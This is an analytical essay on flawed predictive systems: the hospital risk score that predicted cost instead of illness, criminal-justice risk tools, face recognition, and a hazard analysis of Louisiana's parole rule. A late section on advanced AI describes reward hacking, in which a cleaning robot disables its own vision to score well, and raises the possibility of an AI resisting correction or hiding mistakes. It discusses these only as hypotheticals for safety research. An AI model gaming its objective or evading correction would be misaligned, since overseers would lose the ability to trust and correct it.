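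Such a low threshold makes sense if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a safety officer's time, but it is much harder to justify if some of those alarms end with police pointing guns at a teenager. The right threshold therefore depends on how reliably staff can call off an alert, which a test of the software alone would not measure.

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, called for a review of the district's procedures. He told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes really wrong, "you have multiple failure points". The district decided to retrain staff every year and clarified what principals and school resource officers should do about after-hours alerts. Clearer instructions should help, but they still depend on a principal remembering to check whether an alert is live. The system could remove that step by showing a cancellation to everyone who received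 the alert and requiring them to confirm they have seen it.

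## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

At Kenwood High School, police could see within minutes that the alert was false. A hospital that leaves a sick patient out of a programme may never find out, because nothing visibly goes wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined such an error in *Science* in October 2019. American hospitals were using a commercial risk score to find the patients who most needed extra care, but the score predicted how much patients would cost. The researchers could trace the harm to the target variable because they had the score's inputs, its predictions and data on what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get all three.

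### How the programme chose patients

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce and software helps to allocate them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the US each year. According to Government Technology, the product in the study was Impact Pro, sold by the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

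Impact Pro used a year of insurance claims data, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent details to their primary care doctor and asked whether the programme would help.

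### Equal scores and unequal illness

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. At each risk score, they compared how ill the two groups were in the year the score was meant to predict. At scores around the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

Test results showed the same pattern. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These results are useful evidence because they depend less on what a doctor chose to write down than a count of diagnoses does.

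Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated how many places Black patients had lost because of the error. In a simulation, they replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure, 46.5 percent, is better read as a measure of the gap than as the share a fair score would select, which is how people often quote it. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, and it only replaced white patients with Black ones. The models the researchers built fell far short of 46.5 percent.

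### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Two invented patients show how accurate cost predictions can coexist with the gap in illness. Carol and Denise both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and depression. Carol sees her specialists regularly and has a planned operation, and her care costs $12,000 in the year. Denise can't easily get time off work, so she skips the specialists and ends up in the emergency department once. Her care costs $9,000. A model predicts both costs exactly, and the programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not, although they are equally ill and the model made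 no error in the task it was trained for.

At the hospital, Black patients were in Denise's position more often than white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

A little algebra shows what this does to a score. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $k$ dollars to a white patient's yearly cost, and that a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $d$ dollars less. If the score $R$ equals the average cost in both groups, the average number of conditions among people with that score is

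$$H_{white} = \frac{R}{k}, \qquad H_{Black} = \frac{R+d}{k}$$

and the gap is $d/k$. With $k$ at $3,000 and $d$ at $1,800, white patients with a score of $12,000 have 4.0 conditions on average and Black patients have 4.6. Real costs don't rise in such a straight line, but the lesson carries over. A better algorithm or more data would not shrink the gap, because the gap comes from the difference in spending and the model is right about that.

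To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or find child care even for people with insurance, and to how doctors and Black patients interact. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

Black patients at the hospital were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Their scores were only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and should have been higher still. Their total costs were also higher, so someone who checked only average scores and costs might have wrongly concluded that the score favoured them.

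### Why cost seemed a reasonable target

The designers had good reasons to predict cost. Insurers record every payment, so the data are complete and already in one place, while health has no single agreed measure. Sicker people also usually cost more to treat. And the programmes exist partly to save money, so the people who pay for them care about future bills.

Predicting cost was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who wanted to do well in that comparison had good reason to predict cost too.

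This reasoning is weak because care management doesn't lower all costs. It works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on things like primary care and help at home. A patient with an expensive planned operation may gain little from it. So even a payer who cared only about money would have done better to ask which costs the programme could prevent.

Testing the model against cost could not have exposed the fault, because a prediction of Denise's low bill would have counted as correct. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth welcomed the study as confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not answer the criticism. New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate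 or to stop using it. The financial regulator opened its Apple Card investigation two weeks later.

### Training on a different target

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 percent of those held back for testing.

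| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The payer would have given up little, because the patients chosen for their chronic conditions accounted for 18.2 percent of avoidable costs, the kind a care programme might reduce, compared with 18.7 percent for those chosen for total cost.

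When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Its Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores would have had. The researchers and the developer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This change cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

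This is strong evidence that the target was the main cause, since the developer changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence about what happened to patients afterwards. The 84 percent comes from an experiment on the developer's own data. The researchers hoped that a later version of the product would include the improvement, but no independent test of such a version appears to be public. They also did not measure how much the missing care harmed anyone's health, and relied on the programmes' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

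Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if it had picked at random among people with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with fixing a small part of the problem, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. A doctor who reviews one patient at a time cannot easily notice that someone else with the same score is healthier.

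### Objections and later analyses

Milliman, a rival company, tested whether predicting cost always produces this racial bias. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined two of the company's models on data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Both models predict cost but do not use a patient's past costs as an input. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages and found practically no gap. In the top 3 percent of scores from one model, white patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 21.5.

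Rode and Leida think leaving out past costs helped, and it may have. But their data also lacked the pattern that caused the trouble at the hospital. Black patients in the Medicare sample had about as many recorded conditions as white patients (9.4 and 9.3) and cost more. In the algebra above, $d$ was not positive, so even a perfect cost model would not have understated Black patients' recorded illness.

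That could mean that Medicare patients get more equal care. It could also mean that many Black patients' illnesses were never recorded, a possibility Rode and Leida acknowledge. They counted conditions from insurance claims and had no blood pressure readings or laboratory results to check the count against. The result shows that a cost target can be harmless in some populations, but a company testing its own product with claims alone can't settle the question. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), which used a different national data set, found that models trained to predict high expense inherited a racial bias.

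Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) provide better support for the point about past costs in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They used synthetic records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate the hospital's data without exposing real patients. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. However many places the programme had, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The extra inputs helped to predict spending but made the score a worse guide to illness.

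This qualifies the advice in the original researchers' guide for practitioners, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it has. The advice is broadly right, but the choice of inputs can make the bias larger or smaller, which is useful to a hospital that has no good measure of health to train on.

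Chronic conditions are an imperfect target as well. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so a model trained on diagnoses can repeat part of the original mistake. The programme can also distort the records. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) splits patients in the synthetic data into high and low at the 55th percentile, once by cost and once by number of conditions. Of all patients with many conditions, 38 percent had low costs, compared with only 13 percent of those in the programme, perhaps because closer supervision led to more treatment and higher costs. The hospital had not enrolled people at random, so other differences may explain this. The analysis probably does not affect the main finding, because Obermeyer and colleagues had checked whether the programme affected Black and white patients differently and found no sign that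 it did.

Checking a score against illness can also mislead if only the averages are compared. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score in the synthetic data into a predicted number of conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the observed average was 1.36, but they matched this closely only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The prediction was 0.78 too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier people.

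The score understated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than white patients'. Modenesi and colleagues found two reasons. First, the score was too low for everyone in the very sick group, which included 49 percent of Black patients' records and 33 percent of white patients'. Second, within that group, it understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. A hospital could reduce the first problem by raising the scores of all very sick patients, but the gap within the group would remain. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, the overall gap fell to 0.13 conditions.

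Other critics think the approach is too narrow. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* objects that Obermeyer and colleagues adjusted the algorithm and largely ignored the unequal care that had produced the data. A new target doesn't help Denise get time off work to see a specialist, but it could get her a nurse, and a hospital can change a target much sooner than the conditions that kept her away.

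### Whether health systems still predict cost

Nobody appears to have counted how many care programmes still choose patients by predicted cost, though using predictive models to choose patients is common. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that 79 percent of hospitals with predictive models use them to find high-risk outpatients. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers and found that 61 percent of those selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring AI for disease management programmes (NAIC, 2025). Neither figure separates models that predict cost from models that predict something else.

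Individual examples suggest that cost is still an accepted target. Three years after the *Science* study, *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) described a model meant to find the people with the highest future spending among 61,850 members of a Medicaid health plan, which covers people on low incomes. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (June 2026), Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg presented a score that adds up 38 chronic conditions, which is closer to what the critics wanted, but they still judged it by how well it predicted hospital admissions and the high costs that follow. Bacaj writes in *Finding the Right Five Percent* (2026) that many programmes emphasise patients' past use of care, though she runs a business that sells an alternative.

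The financial incentive also remains. *New healthcare payment models* (Crowley, Harner and colleagues, 2025) describes economic pressure on payers to adopt budgets based on actuarial risk, and argues that risk scores alone are not enough to decide who gets care.

Testing another target does not always require a large research project. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, and reports that 1,024 patients' records were enough to identify the least biased one. But in 2023 survey data reported by MedTech Dive, only 44 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for bias, while 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. Even a hospital that ran both tests would have missed the bias in the score that Obermeyer and colleagues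 studied if it had checked the score against its own bills.

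## What the cases share, where they differ and what they prove

The table below answers, for each system, the four questions first asked about Ines's loan.

| System | What it predicted | Errors its builders or users counted | Whom the data covered | What people used it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Broward County | A new arrest within two years | Higher-risk labels that proved wrong | People under supervision after conviction | Release before trial |
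| COMPAS, New York prisons | Misconduct in prison | Not known | Not known | Parole |
| TIGER, Louisiana | Any return to prison | Releasing someone who returns | Over 100,000 people released from the state's prisons | Treatment, later a bar on parole |
| Apple Card | Credit risk (details unpublished) | Unpaid debts, presumably | Not known | Approval and credit limits |
| Earnest | Default, and later partly its own past decisions | Default | Not known | Approval and interest rates |
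| Google Photos | The right label for a picture | All wrong labels alike, probably | Too few Black people, according to former employees | Sorting and searching photos |
| Detroit face search | How alike two faces are | Missing the culprit | 49 million images in a state database | A lead, then an arrest |
| Kenwood High School | Whether an image shows a gun | Missing a gun | Not known | Alerts to staff, who could call police |
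| Hospital score | Next year's medical spending | Errors in dollars | Insured patients | Places in a care programme |

Outsiders can usually find out what a system predicted and what people did with the result. The columns on how builders weigh errors and whose records they used contain more guesses, because few builders publish this information.

The hospital score, which predicted cost instead of illness, is the clearest example of a wrong target. New York's parole board made a similar mistake when it used a forecast of misconduct in prison to judge how Glenn Rodríguez would behave outside. Google Photos had a reasonable goal, to label photos correctly, but its training probably treated a degrading label as no worse than any other mistake.

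Other systems did harm when people used them for a new purpose. Louisiana built TIGER to direct counselling to the people who needed it, then used it to withhold parole. A face search can give detectives a lead, but Detroit's police treated a match as grounds for an arrest.

Some of the harm had little to do with prediction. A prison employee ticked the wrong box on Rodríguez's form, and at Kenwood the principal didn't realise that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. The Apple Card case differs in another way, because the regulator did not uphold the complaint of bias. Earnest settled without a trial, so the claims against it remain allegations.

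Which of these cases count as failures depends on the definition. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) lists 28 ways for an AI system to go wrong, and says that a system fails when a decision goes against the objectives of its design. By that test the hospital score succeeded, because its designers set out to predict cost. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident more broadly, as a case where the designer had a goal in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The hospital score fits this definition, since the programme existed to help patients with complicated illnesses. The broader definition is more useful here because it includes harm caused by a gap between the informal goal and the formal one.

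### The argument for safety methods

The argument that people draw from these cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective of a decision system, or the use people later make of it, can leave out something that matters to those responsible for it or affected by it.
2. Measuring the system's accuracy against its own target does not reveal the omission.
3. The resulting harm can be serious.
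4. Therefore, people who build or use such systems need methods beyond measuring accuracy.

The hospital score fits all three premises, although nobody measured how much the missing care harmed patients. TIGER fits them too. Measuring its accuracy would not reveal that it leaves out a prisoner's rehabilitation, and Calvin Alexander lost his parole hearing because of his TIGER score.

Accuracy tests can reveal some failures if somebody thinks to compare results across groups. The overall accuracy of Microsoft's face classifier hid its errors on darker-skinned women, but a breakdown by skin colour and sex exposed them. Such a breakdown would not have helped at the hospital, because the score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

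The conclusion is modest. It leaves open which methods would work, and whether the systems did more harm than good overall.

### People decide badly too

A flawed score may still be better than the judge it advises. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. Crime could have fallen by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could have shrunk in either case. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, according to the research review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

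The researchers faced the same problem as Ines's bank, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. They could get around much of it because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge 80 of another 100. The algorithm would then jail the ten it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

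Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk person facing a minor charge often went free. Strict judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested whether any information the judges had beyond the records, combined with a range of plausible preferences, could justify their decisions. It found no such justification for at least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York changed its bail rules in 2019.

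An algorithm can improve on judges and still treat people unequally. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) compared Black and white defendants in New York who had the same potential for misconduct if released. A machine learning algorithm that did not use race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for the white defendants. This is compatible with the finding of Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared their algorithm's racial disparities with the judges'.

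In a real court the algorithm only advises the judge, rather than deciding alone as it does in these simulations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature in 1,891 cases, and received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment in about half of them.

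| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice made the judge agree with the tool slightly more often but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge made without it, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A more lenient threshold might have narrowed the gap. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

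Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that the judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In a Brookings Institution report, Chohlas-Wood cites a study of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where courts released more people after adopting a risk tool and misconduct did not rise. Studies like this compare results before and after a change, so something else may have caused the difference.

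Judges' freedom to overrule the score could explain some of the disappointing results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides of bail recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city. For 90 percent of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to more misconduct than following it would have, at the same release rate. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm apparently made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

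This research is a good reason not to scrap risk scores because of a few notorious cases. A safety rule that delays a useful tool also does harm, which may include keeping people in jail needlessly. But the field studies also show that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, which supports testing the whole process. The studies mostly concern judges who could ignore the score. Louisiana's parole panels can't ignore it, so the quality of the score matters much more there.

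### Better data and better models

In some cases, the builders just needed to do their ordinary job better. Microsoft quickly fixed most of its face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women, and more training photos of Black people would probably have helped Google.

In criminal justice, better models have made less difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the ranking measure, close to the score of about 0.70 for COMPAS. Evidence on whether machine learning does better is mixed, possibly because the inputs are few and simple, such as age and past arrests. More advanced methods don't necessarily discriminate less, either. Arnold and colleagues found about as much discrimination with a simple regression as with their sophisticated algorithm.

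Better prediction can't help when the target is wrong, as it was at the hospital. Choosing a better target can fairly be called part of building a better model, but measuring how accurately the model predicted cost would never have prompted anyone to do it.

More testing also has limits. Chanda and Banerjee suggest using AI to search huge amounts of video for unusual situations and then testing new systems on them. This might have helped the detector at Kenwood recognize bags of Doritos, but it would not have fixed the failure to tell the principal that security staff had cancelled the alert.

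### Simple formulas that people call AI

Several of these tools are hardly AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors, using weights that appear to come from a logistic regression and to have been rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine learning system in real use, which advised Pennsylvania's parole board.

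The criticism is correct, so COMPAS and TIGER provide little evidence about dangers specific to neural networks. But the argument for safety methods doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. A points table that predicted medical spending would have had much the same fault as the hospital's software.

A formula can also go badly wrong without any machine learning. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe how Idaho used a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental disabilities. After some of them reported sudden cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it. The state had thrown out two-thirds of the records behind the formula because they contained data entry errors or made no sense. The officials who heard appeals felt they had no authority to question the results.

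Simple formulas do have the advantage that people can check them. Chohlas-Wood describes a simulation of a bail checklist that used only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. If judges had followed it, they would have detained 30 percent fewer people without a rise in misconduct.

### Discrimination and policy as separate problems

Some critics would say that these are problems of discrimination or politics, and that calling them safety problems confuses matters. Safety researchers have made similar distinctions. Amodei and colleagues list fairness separately from accidents, and Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded most consumer data products from safety.

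They doubted that such products do immediate harm, and they argued that there is little uncertainty because companies can train and test them on billions of examples. If the former employees are right, that reasoning fails for Google Photos, because a company can have an enormous number of photos and still have too few of some people.

Varshney and Alemzadeh do bring discrimination into safety in another way. They propose a limit, based on a rule of thumb from discrimination law, that works like an engineer's safety factor:

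$$\frac{\text{average harm per person in the protected group}}{\text{average harm per person in the other group}} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

An engineer can enforce the limit on the ratio of harm between groups, but somebody must first decide what counts as harm and to whom. In ProPublica's original counts for Broward County, whether COMPAS passes depends on that decision. If the only harm is a higher-risk label on someone who had no new arrest, it affected 21.8 percent of all Black defendants and 14.2 percent of all white defendants, and COMPAS fails with a ratio of 1.53. If a low score for someone who was later arrested counts as an equal harm, the figures are 36.2 and 33.0 percent, and COMPAS passes with a ratio of 1.10.

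The point about politics is strongest for Louisiana. Governor Jeff Landry wanted fewer early releases, and a result that officials intend isn't an accident. Safety engineers have no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept from parole, but they can check whether the score does what the law relies on it to do, such as separate dangerous prisoners from safe ones, and how many safe people it keeps in prison.

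### A sample of famous failures

Journalists and researchers write about systems that go wrong, and rarely about those that work. Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals, and kept 283 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. That is about a third of the list, but nobody counted the systems that never made the list, so the share is not a failure rate and can't support their description of a market "saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products".

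Incident collections also use the word "incident" loosely. The AI Incident Database has an entry for Virginia's sentencing scores because they failed to lower incarceration rates. That was a disappointing policy result, but few people would call it an accident.

Known cases can also undercount failures, and the 16 known wrongful arrests after false face matches may be an example. In Miami, police told fewer than 7 percent of defendants that they had used the technology. If that figure held nationally, and a wrongful arrest became known only when police disclosed the match, the true number would be about 230 or more. It may well be lower than that, since an innocent person has a strong reason to find out what happened. The rate of wrongful arrests per search can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many searches there have been.

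This objection does not apply equally to all the evidence. ProPublica counted errors among 7,214 defendants, and Obermeyer and colleagues studied nearly 50,000 patients, so both could calculate rates. The cases of Robert Williams and Taki Allen show only that such failures can happen, and how. That is enough to support the premises above, which concern what can happen, but not to show that most such systems are unsafe or to decide how much to spend on preventing each kind of failure.

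### What the cases say about more capable AI

Some writers see these cases as early forms of the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people really want. They expect the problem to become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* discusses bail and parole algorithms alongside self-driving vehicles, and includes models simple enough to fit on a spreadsheet.

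Amodei and colleagues illustrate the common problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If it gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designer never wanted that, but an objective that covers only the box "implicitly expresses indifference" to everything else. Similarly, an objective measured in dollars counted Denise's kidney disease only as an expense.

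"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of its task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own vision. Nothing like this happened in the cases above. The paper differs from Christian in saying that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm. Williams, however, went to jail after a face search that was meant only to provide a lead.

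Critics of this view put more emphasis on institutions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the ideas of Amodei and colleagues with real accidents. In one of them, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers pay too much attention to what the designer intended and too little to the organisations around the system. The Detroit and Kenwood cases fit this account better than they fit the vase example.

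Raji and colleagues go further and call fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI extremely premature, because those fears rest on the assumption that the industry can already get systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. AI systems have become far better at carrying out instructions since they wrote this in 2022, so that part of their argument is now much weaker. Their complaint that institutions buy products without checking whether they work still applies to several of the cases here. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adopted their list of failure types for general-purpose AI, so concern about products that don't work can coexist with concern about losing control.

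Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety and should not be mainly about existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their method favoured this result because their search terms included "robust", which brings in papers on noise, and because they left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, including much of what AI companies publish.

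The cases support one part of the worry about advanced AI. People chose a convenient target, tested the system against it and overlooked what it left out, and they could easily do the same with a more capable system. But the cases provide no evidence that an AI would resist correction or hide its mistakes, because a risk score can't do either. In a test, the hospital score's developer removed most of the score's bias just by changing the target. Correcting a system that can plan and act for itself may be much harder.

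## Safety engineering applied to these systems

The cases show that accuracy tests are not enough, but they don't show which other methods work. Safety engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because software-controlled machines can kill people even when every part works as intended. They look for dangers in the whole system of software, people and rules, and can do the same for a risk score.

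### Why engineers look at the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the gas tank example, holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this and six more of her lessons to AI. Two of the cases above support her claim. The hospital score predicted cost reliably but still kept sick people out of a care programme. The gun detector at Kenwood High School made a mistake that would have done no harm if the principal had known that staff had cancelled the alert.

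Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how a system's parts work together. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, illustrates this with a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that the car could not recognise a crossing truck. They also faulted a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, a problem that an engineer examining only the vision software would have missed.

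Engineers analyse a system like this as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a program or an agency) acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of how the process behaves. A thermostat has a set temperature, a heater to switch on, a thermometer, and the built-in assumption that heating warms the room.

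Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match reality. The principal at Kenwood, for example, believed the alert was live. Dobbe describes a much larger failure in the Netherlands, where officials, partly using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the officials' model should have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health.

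### A hazard analysis of Louisiana's parole rule

Leveson's method for finding such problems is STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis. The analyst lists the losses people find unacceptable and the hazards that can lead to them, maps who controls what, and looks for actions that would create a hazard. They then work out how each of these actions could happen and write constraints, which are rules that somebody must enforce.

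The analysis below covers Louisiana's rule that nobody can get parole without a low-risk rating, which the state currently takes from the TIGER instrument. It is only an illustration, based on public documents. No Louisiana agency took part, and a real analysis would need to involve prison staff, parole board members, victims and prisoners.

It starts from four losses:

- L1: Someone on parole seriously harms another person.
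- L2: Someone who would have lived safely outside stays in prison.
- L3: A prisoner or an officer gets hurt in prison.
- L4: The state pays for imprisonment that makes nobody safer.

In his speeches, Governor Jeff Landry concentrates on L1. If that were the only loss, the safest rule would be to parole nobody, though most prisoners would still be released when their sentences ended. L3 is on the list because hope of parole gives prisoners a reason to behave. Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing because of his rating, told ProPublica that prisoners had given up hope and "turned to drugs and violence". This is one man's account, but the mechanism is plausible. On L4, ProPublica reported that a year in a state prison costs about $37,000 and a year of parole supervision about $2,200.

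The hazards are:

- H1: A dangerous person is on parole without adequate supervision.
- H2: A wrong or outdated rating decides a case, and nobody with the power to overrule it looks at the case.
- H3: Prisoners have little to gain from treatment or good behaviour.
- H4: The people in charge cannot tell how often the ratings are wrong.

A wrong rating is not a hazard by itself, because every instrument makes mistakes. It becomes one when nobody can correct its effect.

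The 2024 law and *Parole in Louisiana* (2026), from the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole, describe most of the control structure.

| Who is in control | Of what | How | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor and legislature | Corrections department and parole board | Laws, budgets, appointments | Prison numbers, costs, reoffending rates |
| Head of the corrections department | The risk instrument | Approves it | Presumably, tests of its accuracy |
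| Corrections department staff | Eligibility | Calculate dates, supply ratings | Court and prison records |
| Parole board | Release and its conditions | Hearings, votes, revocation | Investigations, and statements from prisoners, victims and officials |
| Parole officers | People on parole | Supervision, reports of violations | Regular contact, arrests |

The map shows that the people who hold the relevant information can't always use it. The board hears evidence about how a prisoner has changed, and its guidance says later efforts may outweigh earlier failures. But it can apply that guidance only to people who reach a hearing, and its policy *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) says it has no authority over who is eligible. Another policy, *Parole Decisions* (2024), lists the risk assessment last of eight things to consider and says none of them dictates the outcome. The board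 adopted that policy seven weeks after a law took effect under which a moderate risk rating dictates the outcome.

Prisoners also have no clear way to send information back. A man with a recent disciplinary offence can write to the board after 36 months without another offence and ask it to reconsider him, but the policies describe no such step for a man with a moderate rating. An act of the Louisiana Legislature lets the victim's representative and prosecutors appeal if the board holds a hearing without proper notice, but it gives prisoners no right to challenge a rating.

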